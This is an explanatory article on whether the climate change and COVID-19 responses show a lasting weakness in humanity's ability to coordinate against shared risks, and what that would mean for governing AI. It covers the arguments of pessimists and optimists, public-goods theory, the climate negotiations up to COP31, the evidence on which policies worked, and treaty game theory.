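# Climate change and COVID-19 as evidence about humanity's ability to coordinate against slow or shared risks

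## What is the argument from climate change and COVID-19?

People often use climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as test cases when they argue about humanity's long-term future. Both dangers crossed national borders. Scientists warned of both, and governments negotiated, spent money and passed laws, but both still caused a great deal of harm. Some writers conclude that societies are bad at acting together against a common danger, and will probably be bad at it again if the danger comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Others conclude that societies did cooperate in both cases, though slowly and incompletely.

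Much of AI policy depends on who is right. If governments usually respond well once a danger is clear, it may be enough to improve the science and let policy follow. Otherwise, someone has to build institutions before the public asks for them, and any plan that relies on a competent response later is risky.

### The pessimistic argument

Writers seldom spell the argument out in full. As numbered steps, it has four premises and a conclusion:

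1. Climate change and COVID-19 were serious dangers that many countries shared and that experts saw coming.
2. The world's response to them was inadequate.
3. This reveals a general weakness in coordination capacity, meaning the ability of societies to agree on joint action against a shared danger and carry it out in time.
4. AI poses a problem of the same kind, at least as hard.
5. So nobody should expect an adequate response to AI by default.

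The words "by default" allow for a good response that takes unusual effort, and many people who use the argument are trying to prompt that effort.

The evidence for premise (1) consists mostly of the dates of early warnings. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, traces the climate warnings from the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896, through attention from the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, to a scientific consensus that began to form in the 1980s. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, an interview from the pandemic's first weeks, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that experts had predicted an event of this sort. He attributed the lack of preparation to societies learning by trial and error and no longer paying for defences once they have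 forgotten the last disaster.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, argues for premise (2) in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Leigh counts five outbreaks before COVID-19 (SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika) as warning shots, meaning harmful events that fall short of the worst case and show that a danger is real while there is still time to act. By early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity.

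Premise (3) is the boldest because it infers a lasting trait of human societies from two episodes. Proponents usually support it with a mechanism. In Leigh's version, prevention costs particular people money now, while the benefits come late and are spread thinly across everyone. A government that prevents a disaster also has no visible result to show for it. If that mechanism produced the failures over climate and COVID-19, it should also affect any danger whose prevention has similar costs and benefits, and Leigh applies it to superintelligent AI and bioterrorism. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) *Human Development Report 2023/2024* (2024) took a similar view of institutions, describing shared challenges such as runaway climate change as outpacing the capacity to respond.

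Lawyers as well as AI researchers now make the step to AI, premise (4). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore has made it at least twice. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman gave three reasons why meaningful governance of AI was unlikely. One was the dysfunction of global processes for handling shared problems, with the climate crisis as the main example. Chesterman made the comparison again in October 2026 in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas. The review calls the climate crisis a "stark warning" because action remains difficult even though the crisis moves slowly and scientists broadly agree about it. On this comparison, AI is the harder case because it moves fast, experts do not agree about it, and governments are even less willing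 to act together.

Other versions of the argument also depend largely on speed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) warns that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likens climate change to a "soft takeoff", a gradual rise over a century, and suggests that advanced AI may leave less room for error. The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Nate Soares have drawn their lessons from COVID-19 instead.

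Carlsmith is more guarded about the comparison and lists several differences that could each make people act sooner on AI. AI could do harm that is immediate, direct and easy to trace to its source. The people who release a dangerous system might also suffer badly from it themselves, whereas someone who burns coal suffers little of the damage, and only later. Carlsmith still finds the climate record "sobering".

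### The optimistic version

Optimists mostly dispute premise (2), the claim that the response was inadequate. On climate, they point to projected warming, which has fallen as countries adopted policies and clean energy grew cheaper. UNDP (2024) put global investment in clean energy at a record $1.8 trillion in 2023, almost twice the 2020 figure. On COVID-19, they point to the vaccines. Clinical development and approval of a vaccine typically take five to ten years, according to UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024). The United States authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, nine months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. UNDP calls this a remarkable achievement, though it also describes highly unequal access to the doses.

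Pessimists and optimists disagree partly because they use different standards. Pessimists compare a response with what the danger called for, while optimists tend to compare it with what would have happened without it. A response can fall far short of what was needed and still leave the world much better off than inaction would have, so the two camps can agree on nearly every fact and still disagree.

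Recent work also draws a hopeful lesson from climate change. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) describes an "extraordinary global response" over forty years, including the Paris Agreement, compulsory climate reporting by companies, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science. Chatonsky concedes that these efforts are not enough, but says they far exceed anything that exists for AI and argues that AI should have a panel modelled on the IPCC. The essay discloses that Chatonsky invests in and advises AI companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks, also treats climate as a model to follow. It describes systematic measurement of what companies report, followed by a common framework and then by mandates that changed behaviour.

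Neither of these works predicts that a good response to AI will happen on its own, so a person can judge the climate record favorably, reject premise (2) or (3), and still hold something close to the pessimists' conclusion. More thorough optimists dispute the conclusion itself. According to Chesterman, Maas's book rejects "political pessimism", the view that AI's course is too inevitable for anyone to steer. Stefan Schubert has named a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will react as a danger approaches.

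### What kind of problem is it?

Premise (4) is that AI is a problem "of the same kind". Economists call this kind a collective action problem, in which each party does better by leaving the effort to others, though all would gain if all contributed. For example, housemates who share a kitchen all want clean counters, but each would rather someone else did the scrubbing.

Free riding is enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, such as by listening to a donor-funded radio station every morning and never donating. LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* notes that the same incentive leads each fishing fleet to take what it wants on the high seas, where no government is in charge.

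A global public good is a benefit that no country can be shut out of and that one country's use does not reduce. A stable climate is the standard example. UNDP gives an everyday one, Pythagoras's theorem. A builder who uses it to square a wall takes nothing from other builders, and nobody can stop any of them from using it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic domestic example, a lighthouse, which guides every ship that passes. These two properties also invite free riding. Because the lighthouse guides ships whether or not their owners have paid for it, each owner has a reason not to pay.

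A state can get round this problem by taxing its own people, but nobody can tax countries. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, stresses that no world government exists to supply such goods or to enforce an agreement to supply them. Countries therefore have to want to keep to whatever they sign. Leigh expresses the resulting gap as the inequality MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that at any level M of effort at prevention, the marginal social benefit of a little more effort exceeds the marginal private benefit. Whoever decides on private benefit alone will therefore do too little to prevent the harm.

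A slow risk causes harm years or decades after the choices that create it, as when a lifelong smoker develops lung disease. A distributed risk has causes or harms spread across many parties, so no single party can remove it. For example, one driver who leaves the car at home can't clear a city's smog.

Climate change is a slow and shared risk. COVID-19 was also shared, but once it began, it spread around the world in weeks. The slow part came earlier, in the years when governments chose how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic. The argument therefore combines two rather different dangers, and anyone applying it to AI has to decide which of them AI resembles.

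### Barrett's types of global public good

Free riding is a more serious problem for some global public goods than for others. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* sorts these goods by whose effort determines how much of each the world gets. The book predates COVID-19 by more than a decade, but it covers the threat of a global pandemic as well as climate change, according to the publisher's summary.

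Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on total effort, which Barrett calls "aggregate effort", because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Suppose that cutting one tonne costs a country $50 and spares each of 100 countries $2 of damage. The world avoids $200 of damage, but the country that pays gets back only $2. Each country will therefore make only the cuts that pay for themselves at home. Cuts in one group of countries also raise costs for their industry, so some of the polluting production moves elsewhere, as Barrett explains in a 2006 chapter.

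A disease is eradicated only when every country eliminates it, so one country's failure is enough to prevent eradication. Countries can be less tempted to free ride here, because the last country with the disease gains a great deal by eliminating it, since it and every other country can then stop vaccinating. The problem is instead countries that lack the means to eliminate the disease or refuse to do so. UNDP reported in 2024 that two of the three wild polioviruses had been eradicated and that the third persisted in a few small areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan.

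Inventing a vaccine takes a single best effort, because one success anywhere is enough for everyone. Barrett's chapter describes when countries have reason to pay for such a good. Let C be its cost, B₁ its value to the country that wants it most, B₂ its value to the next, and so on down to B_N. If B₁ > C, the first country has reason to pay the full cost, and the others benefit for free. Polio vaccine met this condition for the United States. If B₁ < C but B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N > C, no country gains by paying alone although together they would, so they have to pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Vaccines for tropical diseases tend to lack funding because the rich countries that could pay for them do not suffer from the diseases.

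Refraining from nuclear weapons tests is an example of mutual restraint, where the good consists in countries not doing something. Barrett's summary table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, records that such goods need no financing but that enforcing an agreement on them is hard. There is no bill to split, and each government may still prefer a world in which the others hold back and it does not. (The table also has a fifth type, coordination on common standards, in which a country mainly wants to do whatever its neighbours do and agreements need little enforcement.)

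Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, criticises this last step in the scheme, objecting to Barrett's treatment of bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Many people have no opinion on those technologies, and some would welcome them. Even a wise ban supplies a public good only if people everywhere recognise it as a benefit. The objection would also apply to restraint over AI wherever governments disagree about the danger.

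These types help explain the mixed record on COVID-19. UNDP divides the response into the science behind the vaccines, which was a single best effort and went fast; the pooling of money for poorer countries, which was a total effort and suffered from free riding; and the control of transmission, which depended on the weakest link. Optimists tend to cite the vaccine science, while pessimists tend to cite the other two. AI may also involve a mixture of types. AI Impacts classed the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, and agreement not to race for advanced AI or monopolise its benefits as mutual restraint.

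### Failing to see, failing to agree, failing to carry out

"The world failed to respond" can describe three different failures, and people who make the argument often conflate them. A society may fail to see a danger, see it but fail to agree on what to do, or agree on what to do but fail to do it.

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact is a clear example of failed execution, uncomplicated by any natural hazard. The euro countries knew that one government's overspending could hurt the rest, and they agreed on rules against it. When governments challenged the rules in late 2003, the system broke down because, according to Barrett's chapter, the threat of punishment was not credible. The global effort to share COVID-19 vaccines also fell short of its stated principle. COVAX, the scheme for getting doses to poorer countries, used the slogan "No one is safe, until everyone is safe",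 but by UNDP's account the rich countries then faced the question of who should pay and how much, and each could wait for the others.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed at an earlier stage, even though its negotiators recognized the danger. The United States declined to ratify it. Its limits applied only to 38 wealthy countries, and according to Anomaly, this gave more than 150 others an incentive to free ride.

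Failures to see a threat are hard to separate from failures to cooperate. When SARS, a new coronavirus disease, broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret and other countries lost the chance to defend themselves. Those countries were uninformed partly because governments had never agreed to report new diseases. The international health rules of the time, as Barrett's chapter points out, required them to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had broken no duty to report. Incentives can also discourage reporting. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, several rich countries responded by banning its flights, as UNDP recounts, which gives other countries a reason to stay silent.

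The distinction matters for premise (3). Coordination capacity is the ability to agree on a plan and carry it out, so a disaster that took everyone by surprise would be weak evidence about it. The pessimists need premise (1), that experts saw these dangers coming, to rule out surprise. The distinction also affects which remedies would help. Better monitoring does nothing for countries that already know about a danger but cannot agree on a response, and a new treaty does little where governments ignore the treaties they have.

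Carlsmith concentrates on what happens after people have recognized the danger from AI. Early misbehaviour by AI systems might convince nearly every cautious developer that the danger is real, but some companies or governments could still press ahead because they judge the risk to be lower or want the profit or power more. Chesterman worries that governments do not yet agree on what the problem with AI is, whereas on climate they had something close to a scientific consensus and still stalled over action.

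## How far has the world acted on climate change?

Governments have negotiated over climate change since the late 1980s, and the world now emits far more greenhouse gas than it did then. But the growth in emissions has slowed, and analysts now project almost a degree less warming by 2100 than they did in 2015.

### From a scientific panel to Copenhagen

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel does no research of its own. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for a country to disown the findings.

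In June 1992, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments began signing the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its aim is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that avoids "dangerous" interference with the climate, though it does not define that level. Rich countries accepted a non-binding goal of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. The convention also created a yearly Conference of the Parties, or COP. Its members have never agreed on voting rules, so the main decisions need consensus, and a few determined governments can block them.

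The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, which required the wealthy countries it covered to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the protocol, which allowed it to avoid the penalty. Barrett's warning about enforcement applies here, since a treaty can punish only the countries that choose to stay in it.

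Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, but left without a treaty. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord in the last hours. Several other countries objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it. The accord still named a 2°C limit on warming and invited each country to list the action it was willing to take. Such voluntary pledges became the basis of the next agreement.

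### How the Paris Agreement works

CCPI's *10 years into the Paris Agreement* lists the three goals of the 2015 agreement: keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while striving for 1.5°C, strengthening governments' ability to adapt, and bringing financial flows into line with low-carbon development.

Each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new one every five years, and each is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, as the research organisation WRI explains. Governments also review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and completed the first one in Dubai in 2023. The treaty requires countries to submit plans and report their emissions, but not to meet their targets. A committee looks into non-compliance but cannot punish anyone. Apart from self-interest, the only pressure on a country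 comes from other governments and its own citizens.

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own pledge, which persuaded almost every country to join. It has 195 signatories, whereas the Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of 38 countries. However, nothing in the Paris Agreement ensures that the pledges add up to its goal.

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and an agency report carried by LatestLY confirmed that the exit is official. That month the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which no country has done. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027.

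### Emissions and pledges in late 2026

Every year, UNEP's Emissions Gap Report compares where emissions are heading with where they would need to be to meet climate goals. The 2026 report, covered in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), estimates that global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. Over 25 years, the older rate would raise emissions by about half and the newer one by about a fifth.

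Total emissions were 0.1 to 0.2 billion tonnes lower in 2025 than in 2024, a difference too small to show that emissions have peaked, because the uncertainty on the total is 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but a fall in emissions from land use offset the increase, partly because 2025 had fewer wildfires. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, also reports that over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

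UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries also deliver their pledges in full, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). If countries kept every pledge, warming would be only about 0.2°C lower and still far above the Paris goal. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the weakness of the pledges themselves.

### The collapse in Antalya

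Turkey hosted the 2026 annual conference, COP31, in Antalya in November, and Australia ran the negotiations. The two countries proposed a general political statement, the "Antalya pact", but the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The conference ended two days late and was the longest in the history of the talks.

The dispute was over fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, governments had called for a transition away from them. It had taken almost 30 years to get an explicit reference to fossil fuels into a final text, John Verdieck of The Nature Conservancy told Paul (2026, *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*). The Antalya draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for deep and rapid emissions cuts, and set an ambition to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35% by 2035 and to expand carbon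 capture. But it did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the COP31 talks. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reports that oil producers led by Saudi Arabia, and including Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, hold the EU responsible for threatening to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. They say the negotiating blocs that did not back the EU's demand together represent more than 100 developing countries. Many of those countries were ready to accept the pact even though they disliked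 its terms on finance. The two accounts are compatible, because a decision that requires consensus fails if either side refuses.

Governments adopted several smaller decisions on adaptation plans, the Adaptation Fund, climate finance and technology, but most were weak or procedural. They also gave three more years to a programme on a "just transition" (help for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels). According to Paul, they put off deciding on a permanent mechanism for this until the next conference, though Carbon Brief lists a limited outcome on it. They could not agree on a $120 billion target for adaptation funding.

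The pact would not have required anyone to cut emissions, so its loss may have little direct effect on them. Two less publicised failures may matter more, partly because national pledges are the part of the Paris Agreement that most needs strengthening. Chatterjee and Kung report that governments also reached no consensus on the work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for what the pledges should contain, and both items go to the next session.

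Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to the target of raising electricity's share of energy use to 35%, from just over 20% today. Others joined coalitions to plan their own move away from fossil fuels. These coalitions need only their members' consent, so Saudi Arabia cannot veto them, but they also cannot limit what non-members such as Saudi Arabia do.

### Measured against the goal

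Governments have failed by the standard they set for themselves in Paris. UNEP now considers it certain that long-term average warming will pass 1.5°C, after what it calls decades of insufficient action. Eos noted that an earlier UNEP report, in September 2026, was the first in which the agency described staying below the limit as impossible rather than unlikely. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) quotes a statement by Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the Emissions Gap Report: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions".

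In the best remaining path that UNEP describes, warming would overshoot 1.5°C, peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century, and return to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. To follow it, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%, which is between a quarter and a third of what is needed. UNEP's looser scenario, which keeps warming below 2°C, requires a 24% cut, and the pledges cover roughly half of that.

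The overshoot path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. That is around eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions at recent rates, and UNEP is unsure whether carbon removal is possible at that scale.

UNEP now measures the gap between pledges and the 1.5°C goal against a path that accepts more warming. Its earlier path assumed strong action from 2020 and almost no overshoot. Under the most generous reading of the pledges, the gap in 2035 would be 25 billion tonnes a year against the old path, but it is 16 billion against the new one. Someone who compared only the headline gaps from one year to the next could mistake the lower standard for progress.

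Climate change is therefore strong evidence for premise (2) of the pessimistic argument. Governments had the science, agreed on a limit, and met every year except 2020, but they will still exceed that limit.

### Measured against the counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the action being judged, so analysts use old projections as a stand-in for this counterfactual. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) reports that the policies in place in 2015 pointed to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. The 2026 update puts the figure for current policies at 2.7°C.

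UNEP's projections have moved in the same direction. In 2019, UNEP expected 3.2°C of warming even if countries kept all their promises, according to Scoop's *UN emissions report*. The last row of the table adds countries' net-zero targets, which are promises to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit by a given year.

| Warming projected this century | Earlier figure | Late 2026 |
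|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C (2015) | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, current policies | 3.1°C (2024) | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, pledges met in full | 3.2°C (2019) | 2.6°C |
| UNEP, pledges and net-zero targets met | 2.2°C (2021) | 2.1°C |

In the first row, projected warming has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015 but is still 1.2°C above the 1.5°C limit. The world has closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the 2015 projection and its stated goal.

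The 0.9°C drop in projected warming from the 2015 projection to the 2026 one matters because damage rises with every fraction of a degree. The drop is also more certain than the range around the 2026 projection suggests. Climate Action Tracker gives a central estimate of 2.7°C and a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, which is wider than the drop itself. But much of that uncertainty is about how strongly the climate reacts to a given amount of greenhouse gas, and this affects both projections. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, warming would be higher in both cases, but the gap between them would remain.

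The timing of the improvement is a bigger problem for the optimists, because nearly all of it came in the first years after the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* describes the period since then as five years of stalled action. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies stayed at 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and then rose again. The Paris Agreement was designed to tighten pledges every five years, but the new round, for 2035, failed to do so and made almost no difference.

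### Why did the projections fall?

A lower projection could reflect policy, cheaper technology or a change in how analysts do the calculation. If the change in method explained most of the drop, the lower projection would not support the optimistic argument that the world is doing better than it otherwise would have.

Changes in method account for some of the fall in projected warming. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection for current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C in a single year, and the projection for pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. Updated methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP warned that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the projection for pledges rose to 2.6°C, which The Brussels Times attributes to the withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Adjustments of this size can raise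 or lower the projections, so a change of 0.1°C from one year to the next means little. It would take many such adjustments in the same direction to produce a fall of 0.9°C.

Cheaper clean energy clearly matters more. Solar power costs 99.9% less than in 1975, by the figures in ECIU's *Ten years post-Paris*, from a British think tank. The oil company BP once forecast that solar would still need the help of a carbon price in 2035. Electric cars reached a fifth of new sales in 2024, six years before the International Energy Agency had expected it, helped by a steep fall in the cost of batteries. Investment in clean energy grew from $232 billion in 2013 to $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice what went into fossil fuels. UNEP, too, finds that solar and wind have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris. (One of the think tank's figures needs care. It has emissions rising only 1.2% since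 Paris, while UNEP's 0.8% a year would compound to about 7%. The two are presumably counting different gases.)

Governments deserve some credit for the progress that technology has brought, because they helped make the technology cheap. The price of solar panels has tended to fall by about a fifth each time the total number ever produced doubles. Early buyers therefore lower the price for later ones, and most early buyers bought because of subsidies, such as the guaranteed prices that Germany offered for solar power from 2000. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) traced the fall in cost to its engineering sources and concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key part, by encouraging private research and larger factories.

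In Barrett's terms, this turned part of the climate problem from total effort into something closer to a single best effort. A few countries paid to make solar panels cheap, and everyone else can now buy them. Germany was one of those countries, and no climate treaty required it to pay. The fall in projected warming is therefore good evidence that societies can respond to a shared danger, but weaker evidence that they can coordinate.

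### Which policies cut emissions?

*Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions* (Stechemesser et al., 2024), published in *Science*, is the most ambitious attempt to identify effective policies. It covers about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022, and it works backwards from drops in emissions to the policies that might explain them. The study used a statistical method to search each country's emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport for sudden, lasting drops that comparable countries did not share, then checked which policies had been introduced around the time of each drop.

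A study of 1,500 climate policies found 63 cases of large emission reductions, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the policies therefore had no large effect that the study's method could detect. The successes were usually combinations of policies, often including taxes or other prices on carbon or energy. Bans and subsidies tended to achieve little alone. Britain's phase-out of coal power, for instance, worked alongside a price on carbon.

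The evidence on carbon prices is encouraging. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations on the Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 schemes and found that at least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21%, or from 4 to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

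Another study gives a much higher estimate for policy as a whole. *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared the number of climate laws in 133 countries with their emissions from 1999 to 2016. It estimated that the laws lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, more than the United States emitted that year.

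The two totals are so far apart because the methods err in opposite directions. Stechemesser and colleagues count only abrupt drops, so they miss policies that reduce emissions gradually. Eskander and Fankhauser may credit laws with reductions that would have happened anyway, since climate laws are easier to pass in a country whose coal industry is already shrinking. Under both estimates, policy has reduced emissions, but the reduction is small compared with the world total of 58.4 billion tonnes.

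Both methods also miss the spread of cheap technology. If German subsidies lower the price of solar panels in Pakistan, emissions fall in Pakistan without any new Pakistani law. A study that compares one country with others will even subtract this benefit, because the comparison countries can buy the cheap panels too. Policy has probably cut emissions by more than the total found in national studies, though nobody has a reliable figure.

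The Paris Agreement's contribution is even harder to determine. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* credits it with national reforms that would not otherwise have happened. Climate Analytics is one of the institutes behind Climate Action Tracker and campaigns for the 1.5°C limit, so it is an interested party. Its claim fits the timing of the years just after 2015, when many countries adopted net-zero targets, but the treaty was also in force throughout the five years of stalling that followed.

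The technological explanation also fits those five years poorly. Solar panels and electric cars kept beating forecasts, but the projection for 2100 barely changed. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that clean sources met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025. Fossil fuel emissions still rose, because people also burn these fuels in vehicles, boilers and factories, and because governments and companies kept building new fossil fuel infrastructure alongside the wind and solar farms.

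## Why has climate action been slow?

Governments recognised climate change decades ago, and scholars still disagree about why governments have done so little. The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, listed the usual explanations in The New York Review of Books: the public is poorly informed, the science is hard, oil and coal lobbies block policies, and people must pay now for benefits that come much later. He thought each played a part but called free riding the fundamental reason.

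Other scholars think the main obstacle is conflict within countries over who pays. The disagreement matters for premise (3) because a failure between countries would be a warning about different future dangers than a failure within them.

### The free-riding model

Suppose 20 countries share a climate. Each can spend money on cutting emissions, and every dollar spent spares each of the 20 countries 10 cents of damage. A dollar therefore prevents $2 of damage worldwide, but the country that spends it saves only 10 cents and ends up 90 cents worse off.

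Suppose each of 20 countries can act on climate change by giving up 1 unit, which brings a benefit of 0.1 to every country, including itself. If all 20 act, each receives 20 × 0.1 = 2 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 1. If one country holds back while the other 19 act, it receives 1.9 and gives up nothing. Holding back leaves a country 0.9 better off however many others act, so each country's best choice is to do nothing. All of them then end up with 0 when they could have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

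A treaty may not solve the problem, because countries can refuse to join or can leave later. Scott Barrett worked out how much a treaty can achieve when nobody can enforce it from outside. The example shows his logic if we assume that members keep up their effort only while they gain from it as a group. A member of a treaty with k countries receives 0.1k and pays 1, so the treaty needs 11 members before its members gain anything. If one of the 11 left, the other ten would only break even and would stop. The country that left would then lose its gain of 0.1, so each of the 11 has a reason to stay. A twelfth country has no such reason to join, since it gets 1.1 outside the treaty without paying and would get only 0.2 (1.2 − 1) inside. The treaty therefore stays at 11 members, and the world gains 11 out of a possible 20.

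Now suppose that each unit spares every country 0.3 instead of 0.1. Cooperation is worth much more, but four members are now enough to come out ahead, so the treaty stops growing at four. The world gains 20 out of a possible 100. In this model, a treaty delivers a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain.

Barrett (1994) used two more general models and found that when many countries share a resource, treaties of this kind can achieve little more than no cooperation would. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) calculated that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation, or 200 can be few enough.

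VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up the 1994 result as a choice between "broad but shallow" treaties, in which many countries promise little, and "deep but narrow" ones, in which a few countries promise a lot. The Paris Agreement is broad but shallow, while the Kyoto Protocol was narrower and more demanding.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between broad membership and strong commitments follows from assuming that all members must adopt the same level of policy. When members may set different levels, a large class of treaties can add members without becoming weaker. The Paris Agreement allows different levels, so its broad membership alone does not explain its weak pledges. In a later model, Barrett found that countries will often do better with a modest treaty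 that everyone joins than with a demanding one that few join.

### Climate clubs and tariffs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a club of countries cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries that had not joined. In Nordhaus's simulations, the only stable groups without penalties cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties were enough to hold together a large group that made deep cuts.

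In the 20-country example, holding back saves a country 0.9, so tariffs that cost outsiders 1 would make joining the club worthwhile. Starting the club is difficult because two small countries buy too little from the rest of the world for their tariffs to hurt, so the first members have to include large economies.

Trade pressure of this sort has worked before, in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first refused to join because it planned to make more of these chemicals. It signed in 1992, when it saw its export market shrinking and members offered to help pay for the switch. In 2015, shortly before the Paris Agreement, India announced that it would double its coal production. Barrett told the outlet that other countries barely reacted.

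The EU's carbon border charge is a partial version of a climate club. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other products have owed a charge for the emissions from making these goods, at roughly the price EU producers pay. The EU subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU collects the money. But a steel mill that sells nothing to the EU can ignore the charge, and the charge covers only a few products, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would fall on everything a country sold to the club.

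### Experiments with shared targets

Real people are often less selfish than the players in these models, so researchers have had volunteers play climate games for money. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2008. Students in groups of six received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a fixed probability.

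When groups that missed the target had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money, five of ten reached it. One of ten did so when the risk was 50%, and none did at 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left. A student who paid nothing in a group that missed the target kept an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The low-risk groups therefore had good reason not to pay, but half of the high-risk groups failed even though paying was clearly better for everyone.

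The target makes this a different problem from the 20-country example. If the others have paid their shares, a player does best to pay too, because the last few euros save the whole group. Players mainly need to trust each other. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that players keep this trust when they are unsure how bad the damage would be, but lose it when they don't know exactly what the target is.

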